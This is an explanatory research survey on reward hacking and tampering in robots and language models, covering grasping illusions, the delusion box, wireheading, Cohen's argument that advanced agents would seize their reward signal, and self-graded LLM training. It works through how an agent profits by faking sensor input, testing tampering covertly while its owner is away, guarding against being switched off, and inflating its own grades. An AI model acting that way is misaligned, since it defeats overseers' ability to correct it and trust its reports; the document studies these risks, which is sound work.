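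They tested this explanation by predicting the results of a second task before training. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block while another cube lay nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so each time it stacked the decoy, it did so in place of the red cube. They predicted from the rule that training would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two. This successful prediction is much stronger evidence for the explanation than its fit to the drawer results, which were already known.

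A benchmark can predict whether a robot will improve without showing what else it will learn. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings of real robots, using labels that people had verified. Its own model, with 8 billion parameters, was the most accurate overall, though models in general were much less reliable with some robots and scenes than with others. Better accuracy on the recordings led to better policies after training, and the paper concludes that the benchmark is a meaningful guide to usefulness. But in *CriticHack*, when Luo and colleagues trained their drawer robot on that model, success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6.

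A robot can misjudge its own success even without a camera. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated arm with two drawers and three boxes received a list of exact positions as input. One network learned from 350 recordings to predict the reward for each task directly. A policy trained on those predictions achieved a high predicted return but almost no true return. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for every step the arm holds up the red box, the policy's true return was 0, although one of the recordings had a return of 736.

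Their alternative trains a network to recognise simple facts, such as whether the red box is in the air, and uses a formal rule to combine these facts into a reward. Policies trained this way held the box up for 1,538 steps on average. In another task, where the arm had to find the green box and lift it, they earned 0.61 out of a possible 1, against 0 for the task-specific network. Both methods also used learned estimates of progress. Without these estimates, the alternative also scored 0, because random movements almost never lift a box.

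The comparison suggests that a network can recognise a fact such as "the box is up" more reliably than it can assess a whole task from a few recordings. The method requires more work from people, who must choose the facts, supply labelled examples and state the task as a formal rule. Li and colleagues found, however, that a language model could correctly translate English descriptions of their four gridworld tasks into such rules.

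### Do the repairs work?

One fix is to train the reward model on more failures. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes several ways of creating them. ReWiND plays recordings backwards, VLAC trains on mismatched examples, and RoboReward relabels recordings so that a success at one task can serve as a failure at another. The drawer robot still learned to open the wrong drawer from RoboReward's rewards, even though relabeling seems well suited to wrong-object failures. *Robometer* (2026) also reports that RoboReward often gave full marks when a robot was supposed to move a bowl but moved something else.

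Manufactured failures may differ from those a robot discovers during training. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest collecting and labelling the robot's own attempts. A cheaper version labels all its recent images as failures, including any real successes among them. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and recent images, and the robot now succeeds in a fraction q of attempts. An ideal classifier then gives a success image the score

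1 / (1 + q)

The score for a success falls from 1 if the robot never succeeds to 0.5 if it always does. Recognisable failures still score 0, so the robot still has an incentive to succeed. But if hidden dishes and a clear table produce the same image, the classifier can't tell them apart, however many images are labelled.

A second camera might help. If errors from the two views were independent and equally frequent, requiring both views to indicate success would raise the share of reported successes that are real from 68% to 98%. In the peg experiment, when a socket began slipping out of a gripper, one wrist camera barely showed it and the other three cameras didn't show it at all, but the model's predictions changed immediately. Extra views help much less when they lead to the same mistake. For example, the upper drawer looks open from every angle, and a model that confuses it with the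 middle drawer may do so in all the images.

A robot can also move its arm out of the camera's view. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a simulator that sometimes placed the robot's arm in front of the workspace. The model earned more reward for returning the arm to its resting position when this revealed more objects, which is the opposite of the incentive behind the grasping illusion. The simulator also subtracted points for misplacing objects and for grasping irrelevant ones. After training, the model recovered from errors 23 percentage points more often and completed tasks without errors 10 points more often. These gains came from the whole training method, and the rewards came from programs that could read the simulator's state, so the results don't show how well a camera-based judge would do.

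Touch sensors could detect some outcomes that cameras can't. A force sensor might register a peg reaching the end of its socket, and scales under the table would still measure the weight of dishes behind the cereal box. The peg experiment shows why such a sensor would be useful, but it doesn't measure how much touch would help, because the researchers used the simulator's record instead.

Asking a person takes longer but can catch mistakes that the sensors share. In the 1,000-attempt example, the owner would need to inspect all 140 reported successes to remove the 45 false ones. She could instead inspect one in ten at random and give a reward of −9 whenever she found hidden dishes. Hiding them would then earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as failing visibly. This works only if she can find the dishes and the robot can't tell which attempts she will inspect.

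Luo and colleagues' repair for wrong-object failures has the clearest measured effect. After each attempt, they re-rendered the scene with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, and Robometer scored the new images. Opening the upper drawer no longer looked like progress, because it hadn't moved in those images. Success in simulation rose to 31.3%, about as high as with the simulator's record, while wrong-drawer failures stayed at 16.0%. On the real arm, success was 18.3% and wrong-drawer failures were 10.8%.

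The method needs no labels, but it needs a model of the scene that can redraw each object in a different place. The researchers had one because they trained in simulation and used the real arm only for testing. Re-rendering would expose the dishes if the robot had slid the cereal box in front of them, because it would put the box back. The dishes would stay hidden if the robot had pushed them behind the box, because the instruction names the dishes and the method leaves them where the robot put them.

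## Why can an agent's observations not rule out a false reward?

A robot that hides the dishes behind the cereal box gets the same image as one that clears the table, so it gets the same reward. Better cameras and detectors make hiding the dishes harder, but the robot still learns about its reward only through those instruments. Since 2011, several researchers have studied idealised agents that plan perfectly, asking whether such an agent could discover from its own observations that a reward was false, and whether it would then have any reason to avoid that reward.

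### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They call it the delusion box. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a program, d. If the world sends out the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

o_t = d_t(oᵉ_t)

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The table-clearing robot has a crude delusion box if it can tape photographs in front of its lens.

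Ring and Orseau compared four agents. Each considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The agents differ in what counts as utility.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward in its observations | Yes, to show a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal soon, as judged from its observations | Yes, to show the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
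| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to show something predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently |

The reinforcement learner may not be sure that it has a box. Let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box earns at least P per step. Not using it earns at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box always pays the maximum of 1. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

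P > 1/(2 − r̄)

This threshold is 83% for an agent that earns 0.8 a step by honest work and 56% for one that earns 0.2. The calculation strongly favors honest work, so a real agent might start much sooner.

The goal seeker uses the box at a lower P because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If clearing the table takes eight steps and the box can show a clear table in one, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The prediction seeker can program the box to show an endless black image, and so it creates the dark room that Friston's critics described.

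The knowledge seeker gains little from the box because it wrote the program and already knows what the box will show. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But clearing tables is not one of its goals, and it might also keep watching the noisy television. Ring and Orseau model environments as deterministic programs, so every coin flip on the screen would rule out roughly half of the programs that still fitted the agent's observations, and the agent could count that as knowledge indefinitely.

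An agent that gives itself perfect reward can still be harmful. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker must replace their observations to do this, so they can no longer see the world, but the reinforcement learner has to falsify only its reward and can keep observing. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to that code is a program that always takes the same action and earns no reward. The best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It protects its code because it gets a reward of 1 for as long as the code stays intact. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as rigorous theorems.

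### Why treating reward as evidence doesn't help

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it makes no difference by itself to have an agent treat reward as evidence about what its owner values, and pursue that, instead of pursuing reward for its own sake.

In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. A judge who knows the true utility function, u*, looks at the state and issues an inner reward, ř = u*(s). The agent never sees ř. It sees

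r = d_s(ř)

where d_s is the self-delusion function. It depends on the state because the state includes the agent's sensors. If they are intact, d_s leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has rigged them to report 1, d_s turns every inner reward into 1.

Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that should get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose its best move leads to a win 70% of the time and a loss otherwise, while rigging the sensor that reports its reward loses the game for certain. An ordinary reinforcement learner expects 0.4 from honest play and 1 from the rigged sensor, so it rigs the sensor. An agent that directly values winning positions expects 0.4 from honest play and −1 from rigging, so it plays chess. But someone has to tell the second agent which positions are good. That is easy in chess and hard for a goal such as making people happy.

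An agent that learns its values from reward starts with a list of candidate utility functions. After it sees reward r in state s, it keeps only the candidates for which u(s) = r. Its estimate of the state's value is then

Σ_u C(u | s, r) u(s) = r

where C(u | s, r) is the probability it now gives each candidate. Every candidate left on the list assigns r to this state, so the average must be r as well. The agent values the state at whatever reward it saw, and it ranks its actions exactly as the ordinary reinforcement learner does.

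For example, the chess program might start 99% sure that its judge likes wins and 1% sure that its judge likes losses. It rigs the sensor, loses, sees a reward of 1, and concludes that the judge likes losses. Everitt and Hutter compare this to deciding to look in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. They then restrict which actions the agent may consider.

The program goes wrong because it treats the observed reward as the inner one. It could discount a rigged reading if it had an accurate model of how readings relate to the judge's real opinion when somebody has interfered with the sensor. But it can't learn that relationship from experience because, as Everitt and colleagues point out in a similar case, the agent never observes the intended reward and so has nothing to compare the readings with. The designer has to supply the relationship, and may get it wrong.

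### The paths from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues also developed a way to find where an agent might benefit from tampering. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first may affect the second. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. An agent can have such a goal only if the diagram has a path of arrows from one of its actions, through the event, to a reward.

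Their running example is a small grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. In one version, two special tiles hold the numbers that the reward function uses:

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Stepping on a tile switches its number between −1 and 1. The numbers start out wrong, with −1 for diamonds and 1 for rocks, but the agent can visit the user to have them corrected. It gets the most observed reward by staying away from the user, setting both numbers to 1 and pushing everything into the goal area. If one diamond and two rocks end up there, the observed reward is 3 per step and the intended reward is −1.

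In another version, the reward function is correct but the sensors aren't safe. The agent sees four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a little picture taped to the camera lens. The agent does best by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. It can therefore reach reward in two ways:

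action → diamonds moved → observation → reward

action → sensors altered → observation → reward

Both paths affect the reward only through what the observation contains. The agent may remember which path it took, but the reward does not indicate whether either path was cheating.

Tampering with its sensors can deprive the robot of useful information. If it uses one camera both to see and to earn its reward, a photograph over the lens stops it from seeing the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the incentive to tamper, and that the incentive is stronger when the reward comes from a separate camera, because the robot can cover that camera and still see.

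A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists. If no path runs from the action through the sensors to the reward, the agent can't gain reward by altering the sensors. If there is a path, the agent might gain reward this way, but an arrow only means that an effect is possible. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state has nothing to gain from changing that function, even though the path exists.

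### Two explanations that fit the same rewards

The agents discussed so far knew, or had come to believe, that tampering was possible. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) asked what an agent would conclude if it had to work out for itself where its reward came from. They argue that the agent can never tell whether it is being rewarded for the message it receives or for what the message reports. It may conclude that we were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

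In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by starting from the most favourable case possible, in which a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer reads the number and gives it to an agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it must learn how its actions affect its reward. Everything it has seen fits both the "distal model", in which its reward is the number on the box, and the "proximal model", in which its reward is the number the camera records.

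The table-clearing robot is in the same position. Its reward may depend on the table or on the image of the table. Bayes' rule describes how its experience should change the odds:

P(image | data) / P(table | data) = [P(data | image) / P(data | table)] × [P(image) / P(table)]

Here "image" and "table" stand for the two explanations. While nothing blocks the camera, both predict the same rewards, so the fraction in the first square brackets is 1. If the robot starts with odds of 1 to 9, it will still have those odds after a million steps with the camera unblocked. Cohen's earlier paper on a boxed agent, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), makes the same point about a computer's memory. An agent might think that its reward is what the operator gives or what the computer has stored, and both explanations can be accurate if nobody has ever tampered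 with the memory.

Only a test in which the two explanations imply different rewards can change their relative odds. For example, the robot could cover its camera lens with a photograph of a bare table while dishes are still on the real one. If its reward program uses the image, the robot gets full reward, which rules out the explanation that reward depends on the table itself.

A test can also count against one version of the signal explanation. If scales under the table produced the reward, the photograph would earn nothing, and the robot could rule out the camera as the source of the reward. But its experience would still fit the explanation that the reward comes from the reading of the scales, or from the number in the computer's memory. Some signal always delivers the reward, so no test can rule out an explanation based on the last signal in the chain.

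An interviewer asked whether engineers could cover the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some way to send that message, such as a button. The agent's experience would then fit the explanation that reward is the number in the image whenever nobody presses the button. He thought such tricks might still be worth studying, because they make that explanation more complicated and an agent might therefore consider it less likely.

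### When it pays to find out

Suppose the table-clearing robot has 1,000 steps left. Dishes keep arriving, and clearing them earns a reward of 0.8 per step. Covering the lens with the photograph earns 1 per step if reward depends on the image and 0 if it depends on the table. The robot assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the reward depending on the image.

If it never covers the lens, it earns 800. If it covers the lens all the time, it expects 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is far worse. But it can also cover the lens once, look at the reward, and then do whatever pays better:

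0.1 × 1 + 999 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 819.3

The test gains 19.3 in expectation, even though the robot thinks it will probably fail, because a failed test loses the robot one step's reward while a successful one increases its reward for the rest of its life. If the reward program does use the image, the test will succeed whatever the robot believed beforehand, and the robot will then receive 1,000 in reward without clearing another dish.

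With N steps left and a probability p for the image explanation, the expected gain from one test is

0.2p(N − 1) − (0.8 − p)

At p = 0.1, running the test and clearing the table are equally good with 36 steps left, and with fewer the robot should just clear the table. With 1,000 steps left, the test is worth running if p is above 0.4%, and with a million, if p is above 0.0004%. So an agent with a long future should run the test unless it is almost certain that its reward depends on the table.

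The test also has to be safe for the robot. Its gain over 1,000 steps is wiped out if there is a 2.4% chance that the owner catches it covering its lens and switches it off for good. This could deter a clumsy robot, but a cleverer one might cover the lens for a single frame while the owner is out of the room. A language model rewarded by its own grades doesn't need a photograph, because it can give a bad answer full marks.

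### What the argument assumes

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists the six assumptions behind the 2022 paper and discusses how each might fail. The table below restates the assumptions more plainly.

| Assumption about a very advanced agent | A case where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do | An agent that doesn't try to explain its reward |
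| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | An agent built to be pessimistic about untried actions |
| 3. It isn't strongly biased against the signal explanation from the start | A program that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4. It can test the explanations cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, the agent can probably achieve it, given enough possible actions | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
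| 6. It can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible | An agent no more capable than people |

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run the test and start to pursue the signal. The robot example suggests that the second and fourth are fairly modest for an agent with a long future, since even a small suspicion makes a test worthwhile. The conclusion depends more on the third and on the first, which is the subject of the dispute about reward-seeking.

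Assumption 3 concerns the agent's starting odds. A standard idealisation, also used by Ring and Orseau, halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit needed to write it down. Under that rule, the robot wouldn't run a test over 1,000 steps if the image explanation took 8 bits more than the table explanation. Over a million steps, the difference would have to be 18 bits. For a chess program the difference is probably enormous, because it would need to describe the Earth and a computer on it before it could describe its own reward signal. A household robot already needs to know about cameras, computers and people, so describing the signal takes few extra bits. Cohen therefore expects the assumption to fail for chess programs and to hold for most agents that do useful work in the real world. However, he allows up to a 25% chance that it fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents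 whose makers take no special precautions.

The fifth and sixth assumptions are about what happens after the test. A robot that knows its reward comes from the image can still be switched off by its owner. If she has a 1% chance at each step of noticing the photograph and switching the robot off, it can expect only about 100 of its next 1,000 rewards. Locking the kitchen door could gain it up to 900 more. An agent that could plan on a larger scale would have the same reason to secure its camera against everybody. Cohen argues that the camera would never be secure enough, because the agent could always use more energy and materials, which people also need, to make the loss of its reward a little less likely.

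One interviewer suggested that the danger might come from the agent's drive to prevent interference, not from its mistake about the signal. An agent that correctly pursued the number on the magic box might also seize power to protect it. Cohen agreed that it might, but said that such an agent would by definition be making the world better. If the reward instead came from a person typing in how satisfied she is, an agent that cared about her satisfaction would have a reason not to take over, because she would object, while an agent that cared only about the typed number would have no such reason. So it matters which explanation of its reward the agent adopts, but much of the danger comes from its long-term plans and its ability to carry them out.

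In the same essay, Cohen disagrees with Everitt and colleagues about tampering with the reward function, which he calls a phantom problem for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. If the designers give such an agent its reward function, it doesn't need to model the function as part of the world, so it has no idea that its actions could change the function. But it would still have a reason to control the observations that go into the function, which is the problem with the photograph.

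Cohen estimates at least a 39% chance that AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe if people deploy human-level AI by 2070. That figure depends on his guesses about future laws, who will build such agents, and how often the assumptions will hold. The formal argument doesn't supply those numbers.

### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

All of these models assume an agent that chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward or utility. They describe what such an agent would do, but they can't show that training produces one. In the post *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputes that it does. According to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Turner argues that agents would aim at reward only under conditions too narrow to apply to future AI trained by reinforcement learning, while another writer, Gwern, disagreed, saying that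 a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward.

Hear This Idea illustrates Turner's side with dogs. We usually imagine training a dog with treats, so that it comes to want them and may raid the cupboard. We could instead take ten puppies from a litter, breed from the one that does a task best, and repeat this for many generations. No dog ever gets a treat or learns that anyone is scoring them. The resulting dogs would be good at the task and have no particular reason to interfere with the scoring.

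Many training methods work a little like this, because they reinforce only actions that the agent has tried. Suppose the robot accidentally covers its lens once in a million steps on average. In 1,000 steps there is only a 0.1% chance that it does so at all, and if it doesn't, training won't make it any more likely to use the photograph. The planning robot would have run the test straight away in the same 1,000 steps.

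This protection weakens as training gets longer. In a billion steps, the same robot would cover its lens by accident about a thousand times, and each time the reward would make it a bit more likely to do so again. The gripper that moved in front of the camera didn't need to understand what a reward was. So even if Turner is right about what agents want, they may still learn to tamper in ways they find by accident during training, though they would have no reason to invent new ones.

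Cohen replies in his essay that an agent can't become extremely good at getting reward in many different settings without trying to get it. He imagines an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use the early rounds of each game to find out what raises the score, and then do more of it. He says that this amounts to deliberately pursuing reward, and that an agent that learned to do this in games would find the same strategy useful elsewhere.

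Turner's side points to humans, who learn from reward in the brain but mostly don't devote their lives to stimulating it. Cohen answers that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, because they have inborn drives, such as sexual attraction, that appear before any experience could have rewarded them. He accuses his opponents of assuming that the brain starts out blank, which is a little unfair. They accept that some reward circuits are inborn, but doubt that genes can directly specify a goal involving a learned concept, such as death.

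The video game example shows that a capable agent must learn from its score, but it can do so without wanting the score itself. Someone playing a new game watches the score to find out what the game is about. She may still have no interest in a cheat code that sets it to the maximum, because she wants to beat the game. Until somebody offers her the code, she behaves just like a player who cares only about points.

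Cohen's answer is that the player who refuses the code believes that "reward" comes from winning, and that it makes no difference whether we describe an agent as believing this or as simply wanting to win. If so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The question is whether training on ordinary tasks leaves an agent with a strong enough bias towards the task to ignore the signal, which is the subject of Cohen's third assumption. He expects that it usually won't. But his case for this rests on how an ideal reasoner would weigh competing hypotheses, and a trained network may have acquired its preferences in some other way. For example, an agent might refuse to seize its reward for the same reason that Byrnes thinks people refuse addictive drugs.

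Whether an agent seeks reward probably depends a great deal on its design. A program that predicts the reward for each possible plan and picks the highest is built to seek reward, at least as far as its predictions are right. A network trained only by strengthening its successful habits may or may not seek reward. Everitt and colleagues add that the incentives in their diagrams matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them.

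Recent cases of cheating don't settle the matter. The language models that METR caught cheating in 2025 may have wanted a high score or acted out of habit. Luo and colleagues explain why their robot opened the wrong drawer without assuming that it had any idea where its reward came from.

A more revealing experiment would train an agent where it could not get the reward signal without doing the task, and then give it a way to do so. If the table-clearing robot had never covered its lens, but reached for a photograph the first time it found one on the counter, accidental reinforcement of that action could not explain the behavior. If it kept clearing the table, it might care about the table, or it might not have worked out what the photograph could do. To tell these apart, the experimenters would need to check separately whether it understood how the camera produced its reward.

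## What happens when a language model is rewarded by its own verdict?

When a language model's reward is the grade it gives itself, some of its grades will be high by chance, and training makes these high grades more common because they bring more reward.

### Why the top grade always wins

Africa and Ting prove that inflating the grade is the best policy under certain assumptions. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that in every situation the agent can take an action that earns a reward of 1, such as giving itself full marks, and that honest work earns at most r_task on average, where r_task is less than 1.

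An agent that gives itself full marks at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No reward exceeds 1, so no policy can earn more. Now suppose the agent does one step of honest work and then whatever pays best. It earns at most r_task now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference between the two is at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task

An agent earns more by inflating its verdict immediately than by working honestly for one step first, whatever the discount factor γ. If honest work earns 0.2 per step, an inflated verdict earns 1, and γ is 0.9, then constant inflation earns a total of 10, one honest step followed by inflation earns 9.2, and staying honest forever earns 2.

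The margin shrinks as the agent gets better at its task, and is only 0.02 if honest work earns 0.98. But the agent then has no reason to stay good at the task, because its reward no longer depends on the quality of its answers. The proof also covers only the best policy, so an experiment is needed to find out whether training reaches that policy.

### What two small models learned

Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

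| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Score from outside |
| Honest | Yes | Score from outside |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The instructions in the last two conditions were identical, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade counted.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, accuracy was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't, so using the grade as the reward added about 0.37.

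Some of the 0.55 may come from measuring accuracy with ROUGE, which counts how much of its wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. A model that gives a decent summary 0.75 may be using a different scale from ROUGE. But the choice of ROUGE can't explain why accuracy was lower in the Selfgrade condition than in the control, since both were measured with it. A more likely reason is that training reinforced whatever summaries happened to come before high grades.

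Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, which leave less room for it than summaries do. Grades can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate by at most 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time. Africa and Ting suggest that a certain reward from inflation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous, but this limit is a simpler explanation.

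Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can keep a skill that no longer affects its reward, at least for 500 rounds. Africa and Ting say that larger models might resist inflation or inflate their grades more subtly. They also warn that a model that understands how people use its grades might inflate them even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether it is deployed.

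### Judging between its own answers

Practical methods use the model's judgement less directly. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B answer requests and then judge its own answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a typical scoring prompt for such models, which tells the model to award up to five points. The first is for relevance, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. The developer then pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

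After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Yuan and colleagues also report that it became a better judge. These were strong results in 2024, but AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, so a preference shared by both judges could raise the score without making the answers better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods performed poorly in mathematics.

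In this scheme, a model gains nothing by giving every answer five points, because training depends on one answer scoring higher than another. The model's preferences still determine which answer scores higher. A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own text above equally good text from someone else. Here the same model writes every candidate, so the bias can't favour one author over another, but it can favour the answers most typical of the model.

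*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which this preference is the entire reward. The score of an answer y to a question x is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

Training is then meant to change the log-odds between two answers by the difference in their scores. If it does so exactly, each round squares the odds. Suppose the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. The first answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, regardless of which answer is better.

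*LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of methods that use models as evaluators, describes sampling several verdicts and averaging them. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent bias. If a judge adds half a point to any answer in its usual style, the average of ten verdicts still includes that half point. A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better, so detecting the bias requires a standard from outside the model.

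### Votes and confidence

Mathematical questions usually have short final answers, so a program can count how often a model gives each one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this count into a reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains on the questions of a test without seeing the answers. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
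2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
4. The model trains on 32 of the solutions.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. With the same method, however, the Qwen model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and Mistral-Nemo's AIME score fell from 0.8% to zero.

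Zuo and colleagues cite Silver and Sutton's call for agents that learn from experience. But the vote measures only what the model tends to say, so it is not a grounded reward. Intuitor, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for its confidence, which is not a grounded reward either.

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it writes the next one. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the reward is

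self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(V · p_ij)

where p_ij is the probability of token j at position i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and training strengthens those with more self-certainty than the average of the seven.

Zhao and colleagues compared the rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B with each one on the same mathematics problems. The last two columns show results on programming tests, which the training didn't cover.

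| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school maths) | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Match with the correct answer | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Match with the most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, rewarding a model by voting worked about as well as rewarding it for correct answers. Rewarding confidence worked slightly worse in mathematics but better in programming, perhaps because it rewards the whole solution and not just the last line. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It had originally replied with repetitive nonsense, so much of that rise probably came from learning to give a proper reply.

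### Why voting strengthens the most common answer

Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. In a large enough sample, A wins the vote and gets a reward of 1. The rule used earlier for the robot that hides dishes multiplies each answer's probability by e^{r/τ} and rescales. With τ = 1, the odds of A increase by a factor of 2.72 each round.

| Round | Answers A | Accuracy if A is correct | Accuracy if B is correct |
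|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 93% | 4% |
| 4 | 97% | 97% | 2% |

The rewards are the same in both cases. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training on such a reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

Real votes also depend on luck. With 64 solutions, B would beat A and C about 30% of the time, and training would then push the model towards B. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two sources of error. If the model's most common answer is wrong, sampling more solutions doesn't help. If a set of solutions happens to favour an answer the model gives less often, a new set may give a different winner.

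Zuo and colleagues noticed that most rewards can be accurate even when the most common answer is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit". Suppose 12 of 100 solutions agree on a wrong answer, 5 are correct, and the other 83 give scattered wrong answers. Those 83 solutions correctly get a reward of 0 because they don't match the most common answer, so 83% of the rewards are right.

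Most of the rewards on that question are accurate, but training still pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Only the 12 solutions that agree on that answer get a positive reward, and the 5 correct ones get 0, the same as the scattered mistakes.

### How wrong votes can still improve a model

Training by voting can raise a model's accuracy above the share of questions on which its most common answer was initially correct. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) note in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was initially correct for 66.4% of MATH-500 problems. After Zuo and colleagues trained the model, that figure was 85.2%, and even its single answers were correct more than 66.4% of the time. If training on one question didn't affect the model's answers to others, voting could not have raised its accuracy above 66.4%.

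Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that training adds up the changes from every question in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. They estimate that a question's own solutions account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The other questions in the batch have far more effect, so a wrong vote does little damage unless many wrong votes shift the parameters in the same direction.

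A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose every question adds 0.15 units of change in the same useful direction, and 30% of questions also add an error of 1 unit in a random direction. In a batch of 256, the useful changes add up to 38, while the 77 errors mostly cancel and leave about √77 = 8.8. In a batch of 16, the useful changes add up to only 2.4, and the errors leave about 2.2. If the errors in the large batch all pointed the same way, they would add up to 77, about twice the useful change.

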